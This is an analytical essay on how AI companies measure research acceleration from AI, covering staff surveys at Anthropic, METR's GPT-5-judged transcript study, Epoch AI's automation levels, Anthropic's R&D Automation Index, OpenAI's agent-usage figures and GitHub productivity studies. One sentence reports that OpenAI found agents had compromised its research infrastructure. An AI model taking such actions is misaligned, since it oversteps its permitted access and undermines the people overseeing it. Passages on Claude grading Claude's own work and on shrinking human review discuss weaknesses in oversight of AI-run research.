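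Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects strongly to the 4x figure. Its author takes the figure to mean serial uplift, as if every employee worked four times as fast, even in meetings, and considers that very unlikely. He guesses, with low confidence, that the uplift is about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and believes well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

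He also says that a true 4x gain would move his median estimate for when AI will fully automate coding from four years away to about 1.3 years, mainly because so large a gain would mean that AI was more capable than he had thought. So a forecaster who treats uplift as an early warning could reach very different conclusions depending on how respondents understood one question.

Kwa offers a rough check that doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own speed. He estimates from the increase in code merged by Anthropic's staff that coding agents alone make its researchers 2.5 times as productive, and probably more than twice. This assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of their work. In a simpler version of his model, even a 1.3x speed-up on that other work would raise the result from 2.8x to 3.2x, so the true gain could be not far below what staff report. But his estimate also assumes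 that the extra code is about as useful as the old code and that researchers spent about half their time coding before AI. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic has also asked its staff whether a model could do a junior colleague's job. The safety policy in force when it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 required extra precautions once a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic had hoped to rule this out with benchmark tasks, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores it had set as limits. According to the system card, a report published with the model, Anthropic's decision then depended mainly on general impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees.

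None of the 16 believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate such a job with current or near-future scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around a model. Some thought it could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with releasing the model but was alarmed that the decision was based on a survey of the company's own employees.

In a May 2026 review of the risk report in which Anthropic relied on this survey, METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

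Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random and all had answered no, as many as 17% of staff could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. The coarse answer options also don't show how much doubt each person had. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, one question was whether the model had less than a 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level employee within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same as if they had all put it at 1%, even though a 40% chance of automating a junior researcher by the summer would be an urgent warning.

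METR also found that one of the 16 had not directly answered this question. Anthropic had counted this as a no, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. One answer matters in a sample of 16, especially when the reported result is unanimous.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. It also objected to Anthropic's argument, because AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do a junior researcher's whole job.

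Anthropic's next survey, which asked 18 people about Mythos Preview, gave less uniform answers. One person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had for the previous model, but it didn't hold one this time. We therefore can't tell how much of the change since Opus 4.6 comes from a better model and how much from the missing follow-up. A follow-up also needs to include people who gave reassuring answers, because questioning only those who said yes can lower the count but not raise it.

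Respondents said Mythos Preview fell short of a junior colleague at managing itself through a week-long, ambiguous task, understanding the organisation's priorities, checking its work and sensing which ideas are worth pursuing (research taste). Anthropic concluded, more from daily experience than from the survey, that the model couldn't replace its researchers. In June 2026, Anthropic again judged that its newest model, Mythos 5, was well below its human engineers at AI research and development.

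In spring 2026, researchers at Anthropic typically said that AI had quadrupled their output, but nearly all of those asked whether it could replace a junior colleague said it couldn't. Both could be true, because an agent that does most of the coding can save a researcher a lot of time even if she still has to plan the week and check the results.

### Better questions and better-placed respondents

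METR recommends that AI companies ask about value and define it carefully. It also prefers to ask managers or people who study productivity rather than the workers. A manager who decides how much to spend on AI tools has a reason to consider what the team gets from them and doesn't have to judge her own performance. She can still be misled if the team also gained staff or computing power over the same period.

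Redwood Research would rather survey employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means and are interested in forecasting AI, even if they aren't representative of the company. It would also like an outside organisation to run the survey the same way at several companies, and wants each company to publish the exact question, how long people spent answering it, and what its own leaders believe. METR's staff are probably the closest so far to the respondents Redwood wants, and they gave the lowest estimates. This may mean that careful thought lowers estimates. But people who follow the same debate have also read the same estimates, so they could share the same mistake.

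To make people take the question about pay seriously, METR also proposes that respondents face a real risk of losing their AI tools for a month. This would probably deter the heaviest AI users from taking part, as in the late-2025 trial. METR would also ask workers about other useful tools for comparison, and ask employers what the AI tools are worth, which avoids the problem of losing heavy users.

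Surveys can be useful even if the speed-up multipliers people report are inaccurate. They are cheap enough to repeat with every new model, and a company can run one on a model that outsiders can't use. They can also record which parts of research still need a person, which may give more warning of automation than the multiplier does. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff reported the smallest gains for design and planning, and more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work.

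The same forms could show whether alignment research is speeding up as fast as the work that makes models more capable. In its 2025 form, Anthropic already asked respondents which team they were on and whether their role was mostly research or mostly engineering, but it published its productivity averages for everyone together. The 4x median also combines research teams from across the company.

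## Estimates that AI judges make from work records

Work records don't rely on memory as surveys do, because a coding agent logs every request and code change. From these logs, an AI judge can estimate how long the work would have taken a person, or how much of it the AI did unaided. Nobody has to work without AI for the comparison, and a company can repeat it every month. Anthropic (2026) uses a similar approach to study its customers, asking Claude a fixed set of questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how complex the task was and whether Claude succeeded. But the logs don't show what would have happened without AI, so the judge has to guess, as survey respondents do.

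METR has used an AI judge to estimate how much time coding agents saved its staff. Anthropic has used one to estimate how much of its research Claude now leads.

### METR's study of coding transcripts

In February 2026, METR analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced the month before with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It wanted to know each person's "time savings factor":

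time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ estimated time with AI

METR calculated the factor for each person on each day, as follows:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarised the agent's side of each transcript but left the code changes as they were.
2. GPT-5 read the shortened transcript and decided which of the user's requests had succeeded. Praise counted as a success, and so did moving on to a new subject without complaint.
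3. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful work. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero. So did work that existed only because of the agent, such as setting up subagents or fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.
4. For the time with AI, METR added up the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was typing to several agents.

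Suppose a staff member has agents build a feature and repair some tests, and GPT-5 estimates that an engineer would need three hours for the feature and one hour for the tests. She rejects the result of a third session, so it adds nothing to those four hours. Her messages in all three sessions fall into nine ten-minute windows, or 90 minutes. Her factor for the day is 240 ÷ 90, or about 2.7. The rejected session still lowers the factor, because the time she spent typing to that agent counts in the 90 minutes.

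Allowing for variation from day to day, the factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The central estimates were:

| Staff member | Time savings factor | Average number of main agents running at once | Hours with Claude Code per active day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| B | 6.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| C | 5.1 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| E | 3.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| F | 3.2 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
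| G | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

People who ran more agents at once tended to have higher factors. Staff member A often had more than ten terminal sessions open, and wrote such detailed plans that an agent could sometimes work alone for one to three hours while he started others. METR can't tell whether running agents in parallel caused the larger savings, and it notes that the extra tasks may have been less valuable. If the gain is real, METR's randomized trials would have missed some of it, because developers in those trials worked on one task at a time.

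A's figures are hard to believe if we take them literally. Multiplying his factor by his hours gives about 130 hours of an experienced engineer's work per day. He was active on 26 days, so in a month he would have done more than a year and a half of full-time work.

### Why the factor is a "soft upper bound"

METR calls the factor a soft upper bound on how much AI raised a person's productivity, partly because GPT-5 seems to overestimate how long people take. METR compared GPT-5's time estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one person did so for eight more from the resulting code and task descriptions. On average, GPT-5 came within a factor of two or three of the human figure, but it was usually too high.

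GPT-5's estimates correlated well with the human estimates (0.83 on a logarithmic scale), so it could distinguish long tasks from short ones. But a judge that doubled every human estimate would correlate perfectly and still double everyone's estimated time savings. METR also didn't separately check whether GPT-5 was right about which requests had succeeded.

METR suggests several reasons for the overestimates. GPT-5 tends to count a session as successful when the user quits without complaining. It reads each transcript separately, so it misses when one session undid the work of another or retried something that had failed. METR's staff are also faster than a generic experienced engineer because they do the kinds of task they specialise in.

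METR also asked several staff members, at the end of the day or the next morning, how much faster Claude Code had made them on that day's tasks. Every answer was lower than GPT-5's central estimate. Developers in METR's first trial had overestimated how much AI helped them, so an AI judge's estimates are suspect when they exceed the workers' own, even if METR's staff were unusually cautious.

Even a perfect judge would not fix the problems with which work the factor covers. People give agents tasks that suit agents, including some that they wouldn't otherwise have done. In the eight transcripts that one person estimated from finished work, these extra tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The factor also leaves out the rest of the working day. In METR's example, a researcher who codes for four hours with a factor of 4 and spends four hours in meetings, where AI doesn't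 help, has an overall factor of only 2.5. The bound is "soft" because a researcher might gain even more from AI in work other than coding, perhaps by using a chatbot, but METR doubts that this was true of its staff.

The time with AI is uncertain too. The method counts a single short message as ten minutes of work, which may be too much, and doesn't count half an hour of silent reading at all. One of A's transcripts had a factor of 196. He had sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools, a job GPT-5 estimated would take 785 minutes by hand. The method counted only about four minutes of his time, because he was using other sessions in the same windows. If he later spent an hour studying the evaluation without typing, the method wouldn't count it. This error could grow as agents improve and need fewer messages, which would raise the factor from year to year even if people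 spent just as long checking the work.

METR thinks its estimates are good enough to distinguish savings of 1x, 10x and 100x. Estimates that coarse can't show whether a researcher's uplift rose from 1.3 to 2 in a year, unless the judge's errors stayed the same.

### Epoch AI's scale of automation

A researcher might save hours by directing an agent step by step, or by giving it one instruction and approving the result, so we can't tell from a large time saving who was in charge. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a way to record the difference. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks, which economists use to study automation. Its tasks are too broad for tracking AI research. For example, one task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software".

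Epoch therefore drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, using earlier literature and brainstorming. One category, "Run", includes watching training runs for problems, keeping computing clusters healthy and keeping public models available. Epoch split a task in two when AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It also divided tasks that require research taste more finely, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire it.

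Epoch then rated each task from 0 to 5. Anthropic calls these automation levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Label | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | Looks things up or polishes text now and then | Works much as before |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
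| AL4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch based the ratings on its own judgement and calls them "quite subjective". It also warns that full automation might not require every task on the list. For example, AI systems that can share information in other ways may not need to write memos summarising their results. Future AI might even make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case the list would leave out the tasks that mattered. OpenAI has also used the taxonomy to describe where its agents succeed.

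### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic applied Epoch's scale to its own work and published the result in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, which included Slack messages and other documents. It sorted the tasks into 542 groups of varying breadth, 378 of them at the narrowest level. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

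Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. So roughly two-thirds was at AL3, where AI did large parts of the work but a person still made the decisions. AL5 would require an AI system to find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human help.

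The index has an advantage over METR's transcripts because Slack messages and documents include work that people do without an agent. It is also a closer measure of automation than a productivity multiplier. Unlike a single percentage, ratings for each kind of task could show which steps still need a person.

A single percentage also can't show whether AI is taking over alignment research as quickly as other research. Anthropic separately published how it divided its computing power during one week in July. Safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research and development. This might mean that safety researchers rely more heavily on agents than their colleagues. However, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without using much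 computing power.

### How much depends on one line

The headline figure counts only work that has moved from AL3 to AL4. For example, suppose a laboratory has 100 equally important tasks. In February, AI assists with 8 of them, collaborates on 91 and leads 1, and each task takes an hour of a researcher's attention. By August, agents have become slightly better at joining the parts of a task together, so on 25 of the tasks the researcher only has to check the finished result, which saves her ten minutes per task.

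| | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks at AL2 | 8 | 8 |
| Tasks at AL3 | 91 | 66 |
| Tasks at AL4 | 1 | 26 |
| Share of work that AI leads | 1% | 26% |
| Average automation level | 2.93 | 3.18 |
| Researchers' time for all 100 tasks | 100 hours | 95 hours 50 minutes |

The headline figure rises from 1% to 26%, but researchers save only 4% of their time. Conversely, if agents halved the time that people spent on every AL3 task but still needed someone to make the decisions, the headline figure wouldn't change, even though researchers had become far more productive.

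Anthropic's staff may well have seen a much bigger change than the people in this example. But many tasks can sit just below a threshold and cross it at about the same time, so the index can jump without a sudden jump in what AI can do. This makes the trend risky to extrapolate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

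The February and August readings fit very different curves. If we treat February as 1%, a straight line through the two readings reaches 90% around the end of 2027. A logistic curve, the S-shape that the spread of a new technology often follows, reaches 90% in early 2027. We can't use either curve to predict when work will reach AL5, because even a laboratory where AI led everything would still need people to set the tasks and approve the results.

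The percentage also depends on how we weight each kind of task. The alignment researcher from the first section spends 20 hours a week coding 20 experiments with AI, and another 20 hours reading results and choosing what to do next. Suppose her agent leads all the coding and none of the rest. AI then leads 50% of her work if we weight tasks by the hours she spends on them, and 83% if we weight them by the hours they would take without AI (100 for the coding and 20 for the rest).

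Weighting by her own hours can make the share led by AI fall when the agent improves. If a better agent cut her coding time to five hours and the rest of her work still took 20, the share would fall to 20%. Weighting by unaided hours avoids this, but it gives a lot of credit for experiments that she would never have run by hand. A third option is to weight tasks by how much they contribute to the next model, but someone would have to judge that. Companies could report either 26% or 60% for the same laboratory, depending on the weights they chose. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic wants other laboratories to publish comparable figures but acknowledges that they have no standard method.

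### Claude as a judge of Claude's work

Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work. One Claude model gathers the evidence and a separate one assigns the rating, but two models from the same family may share blind spots. If an agent overlooks a flaw in the code and reports that it finished the experiment, another Claude model may overlook the same flaw and conclude that the agent needed no help.

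METR avoided this problem by having OpenAI's models judge the work of Anthropic's agent, but its judge still overestimated. A grader from another company therefore might not fix the index, but it would show how much the ratings depend on the choice of grader, particularly if both graders rated the same tasks near the line between AL3 and AL4.

The low February reading makes it unlikely that careless grading alone explains the rise. A grader that mistakenly moved one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4 should have reported several per cent of tasks at AL4 in February as well, provided that much of the work had already reached AL3 by then. An error that grew between February and August could explain more of the rise. For instance, agents may have been writing more of the records by August, and a grader might take an agent's tidy summary as a sign that the agent had led the work.

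Missing records could have a similar effect. AL3 and AL4 differ in how closely a person directs the work, and people do a lot of directing that leaves no record. Our alignment researcher might spend a morning working out that a badly worded prompt caused half of the effect she had measured, then type one line telling the agent to fix it. The records would show an agent that needed one instruction, and even less of how she chose the experiment. If Anthropic found tasks only through its records, work that people do mainly by thinking and talking probably has too small a share of the index.

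It also matters that Anthropic drew its sample of tasks from July. If it used the same list to rate February, the comparison benefits from a fixed mix of tasks. But the July mix probably includes work that staff took on because Claude had become good at it. The index would then overstate how much of February's original work Claude had taken over by August.

Anthropic could test the ratings much as METR tested its judge. It could take a random sample of tasks, ask the people who did them to rate them on the same scale without seeing Claude's ratings, and publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed. Outsiders with access to the original records could repeat this test. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and says they will monitor measurements like these.

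METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some outside evidence, based on internal data and interviews with staff. According to thezvi's summary, METR heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. That is consistent with an index that puts most work at AL3 and none at AL5, but we can't tell from it whether the share at AL4 is 26% or 10%. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of it.

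Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, in informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

A company measuring itself may understate its results as well as exaggerate them. METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has a commercial reason to show that Claude does impressive work, but a high result could also lead to calls for the company to slow down. Outside evaluators would therefore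 need to check the tasks rated AL3 as well as those rated AL4.

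## Code, experiment and agent counts inside AI companies

AI companies can count some things without relying on an AI judge or anyone's memory, such as the hours their agents run, the code staff merge into the shared codebase, and the experiments they launch. These counts rose very fast in 2026, but most of them measure research inputs or intermediate outputs.

Suppose the alignment researcher from the first section runs agents for a total of 30 hours in one day, at a cost of $1,000. The agent hours and the money are her inputs. The agents' intermediate output is 2,000 lines of code and 20 completed experiments. The finished result would be a finding her laboratory can rely on, perhaps that a standard safety test misses half of the model's bad behaviour. If all 20 experiments share the same badly worded prompt, she has no finding, even though her inputs and the amount of intermediate output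 are the same.

Finished results come closest to measuring research progress, but they take the longest to appear. In a July note on a new way to score agents, METR (2026) calls acceleration in model capabilities "intrinsically a lagging metric" because nobody can observe it until a model has the capabilities. Estimating how much of the acceleration came from AI also requires estimating how much came from human researchers and computing power.

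### OpenAI's account of its research organisation

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, by mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, and each of the top tenth was using more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI calculated these figures at the prices it charges customers, so they measure usage better than they measure OpenAI's costs. By October, the figures had risen to $2,400 for the median researcher and $23,000 at the 90th percentile, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, which summarises the company's November update.

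OpenAI also measured its agents' running time in agent-workdays of eight hours each. In mid-August it used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, spread across many agents working at once.

The total measures how long agents work, not how much they accomplish, so it doesn't mean that they did three days of a researcher's work each day. An agent that spends three hours retrying a broken fix adds as much to the total as one that spends three hours solving a hard problem, and a better agent that solved the same problem in ten minutes would add less. The ratio is also for the whole organisation. The heaviest users spend more than ten times as much as the median researcher, so a typical researcher's ratio is probably well below 3.1.

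Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports a later figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. Because calendar days include weekends, that is about 8 per human workday if researchers work five days a week. Agent time may therefore have more than doubled since August, provided OpenAI counted it the same way both times.

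Intermediate output grew too. OpenAI says that its researchers are contributing code faster, and that experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since at least January 2025 in August 2026. Use of Codex grew at the same time. But OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew considerably over this period, and researchers with more computing power would probably have run more experiments even without Codex.

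Experiments also vary in purpose and in how much work they involve. An agent makes it easy to run ten small tests where a person would have planned one carefully. Between 20 July and 6 August, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI used most of the computing power for one class of training experiments to test new safety and security measures. A count that includes those runs is a poor measure of how fast OpenAI was making its models more capable.

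OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) using Epoch AI's list of research tasks to see what researchers delegate. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Token counts are a poor guide to importance. An agent can recommend abandoning a project in one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines, so planning would probably remain a small share even if agents did most of it. OpenAI says separately that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

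Some of the more persuasive evidence in the account is that researchers asked their colleagues for less help. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in a main channel for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. The decline could have other causes, but it can't result just from agents running longer.

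### The "automated research intern"

In the same account, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while a person defines the task and can step in when it goes wrong. This standard is much less demanding than Anthropic's question of whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, who would have to manage a week of ambiguous work on her own.

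OpenAI itself judged the claim, using "our measurements", and Fortune (2026) also attributes the claim to the company. OpenAI does not state what success rate the system had to reach. The longest tasks with results in its text would take a person four to eight hours, and more than half of the agents' successes on these tasks involved at least one human intervention. The count does not distinguish small clarifications from corrections that saved the whole task.

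An agent with this record could still meet the definition, which allows for human direction. But without a stated threshold, outsiders can't tell what result OpenAI would have counted as missing its goal. The claim is therefore weak evidence about automation, though the success rates behind it are useful. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it could make success easier to check by publishing the required success rate beforehand.

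### How long agents can work alone

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed researchers' requests, and grouped the requests by how long a person would need. It excluded requests with uncertain outcomes, which may have removed many of the vaguest ones. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), reads the results as evidence that agents are far less independent in real research than on benchmarks. The agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that over the first seven months of the year they had an 80% success rate on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that July was close to the average for the period. On METR's coding benchmark, by contrast, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on tasks of about three hours.

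OpenAI describes the trend more favourably. In the caption to its month-by-month chart, it says that success rates on researchers' tasks "have increased over time", and in the text it says that they generally rose across several task lengths. Both descriptions can be right. Naam looks only at unaided success, and only at the length where it reaches 80%. Agents could have improved a lot on longer tasks, where they started far below 80%, without moving that point much. OpenAI's November figures for success without human intervention, as TechRadar reports them, show large gains on longer tasks:

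| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam's 15 minutes therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's agents stopped improving in 2026. Still, as OpenAI warns, some of the improvement in the table may come from a change in what researchers delegate. If they learned to hand over only the four-hour tasks that suit an agent, the success rate would rise even if the model didn't improve. From January to July, researchers could instead have given better agents harder tasks of the same length, which would have kept the success rate flat.

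The choice of 80% also matters a great deal. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* put the 80% length at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. If success falls steadily with each doubling of task length, the October figures in the table imply a 50% length of a little over two hours for OpenAI.

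The 50% length may be more relevant to uplift, and the 80% length to automation. A researcher who can check an answer in five minutes may gain a lot from an agent that fails half the time. An agent working alone has to get many steps right in a row. If it has an 80% chance of getting each step right and nothing catches its mistakes, it will complete ten steps only about 11% of the time.

Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real AI research, though he concedes that the tasks differ. Part of the gap may arise because the time estimates assume people with different levels of skill. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI says only that its estimates are for "a human", but if it means one of its own specialists, that alone could explain most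 of the twelvefold gap between 15 minutes and three hours. Naam's later and larger gaps, 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, are less secure because they rely on extrapolating METR's results to newer models from a general capability score.

### Anthropic's code and sessions

Anthropic's June 2026 figures are mainly about code. The company says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. But if an engineer spends as long instructing and checking an agent as she would have spent typing, the agent can write all her code without making her any faster.

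Anthropic also says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere, the same document compares it with 2021–2025. The two comparisons can't be exactly equivalent. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then started to rise, so including 2025 in the baseline should produce a smaller multiple.

If engineers merge eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times as much as they used to merge in total. Engineers with coding agents are unlikely to type more code by hand than before. Anthropic explains that its records miss some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes automatically generated files. Lines of code evidently include a lot that nobody would consider an engineer's work, and Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement"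 of the productivity gain. In the March poll, its research staff estimated their own gain at fourfold.

Anthropic also reports Claude's success rate in staff coding sessions. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such session, an engineer gave Claude access to a cluster where tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days.

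Anthropic counts a session as a success if a Claude model judges that the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. Anthropic groups sessions by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI groups tasks by how long a person would need. An open-ended problem can be short, so OpenAI's much lower success rates on long tasks don't show that its agents are worse.

All this code has made human review a new bottleneck at Anthropic. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before engineers can merge it. This would relieve human reviewers of some work, but when Anthropic ran the tool on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website.

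### How much of the extra code becomes finished software

Outside AI companies, economists have been able to follow the extra code further. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their activity changed. These are their estimates for developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents:

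| What they counted | With AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The closer the measure is to something a user could install, the smaller the gain. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to steps that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate how easily extra output from one step can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next, and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means not easily at all. We can see how restrictive this is by giving the two equal weight in their type of formula:

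finished output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With code and human effort both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and unlimited code would add no more than that. Further gains would require more human effort or AI taking over the human step.

Release counts are also an imperfect measure of results, because a developer might put more improvements into each release instead of releasing more often. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either the additional apps weren't very good or users hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which. Neither the marketplaces nor GitHub covers software that companies build for themselves, which is most of what an AI researcher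 writes.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from 802 of the firm's developers. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, 2.09 times the earlier figure.

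Some of that rise might have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, through an immediate jump of about 12% and a larger gain that grew as developers kept using the tools. The larger part is less certain, since productive developers may use AI more. The gain from adopting AI was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it wasn't statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed the maintainers of large, old projects.

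The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, and automated review largely filled the gap.

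Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes after this, which is some evidence that quality didn't collapse. It is weaker evidence about problems that take longer to appear, such as code that nobody understands well enough to modify a year later. He and his colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending.

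AI developers' public code shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* looked at repositories from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with one. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may be due more to which contributors use AI than to how reviewers treat AI-written code. For "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

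Alignment researchers face a similar bottleneck in reviewing experiments. If a researcher runs 20 experiments and nobody reads them carefully, a misleading result can go unnoticed even if the code runs perfectly. An automated reviewer can look for bugs, but it is harder to check whether an experiment measures deception or just the model's response to an odd prompt.

### Separating AI from everything else that changed

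Companies usually compare this year's counts with those from an earlier year, but working patterns aren't all that changes between the two. OpenAI's computing power has been growing, and the tools that generate the records change quickly. OpenAI says this is why its figures cover most but not all agent use. If a company starts recording a tool that its staff already used, recorded agent hours will rise even though nobody is working differently.

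It is also hard to tell whether a better model caused a particular jump. Anthropic marks the release dates of eight Claude models on its chart of code per engineer, so readers may link the releases to the rise. He et al. tested this inference by adding a fake release in August 2025, when no new model came out. The fake release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, because developers were using more AI every month anyway.

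Spending can also grow much faster than the work it produces. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, about 20 times, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. Using spending as a measure of uplift would greatly overstate its growth.

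Work that nobody would have done by hand is harder to value. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that otherwise wouldn't have happened, so this is task substitution rather than four years saved. The fall in errors is a real benefit, but it may be worth far less than four years of an engineer's work.

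### Counting finished research

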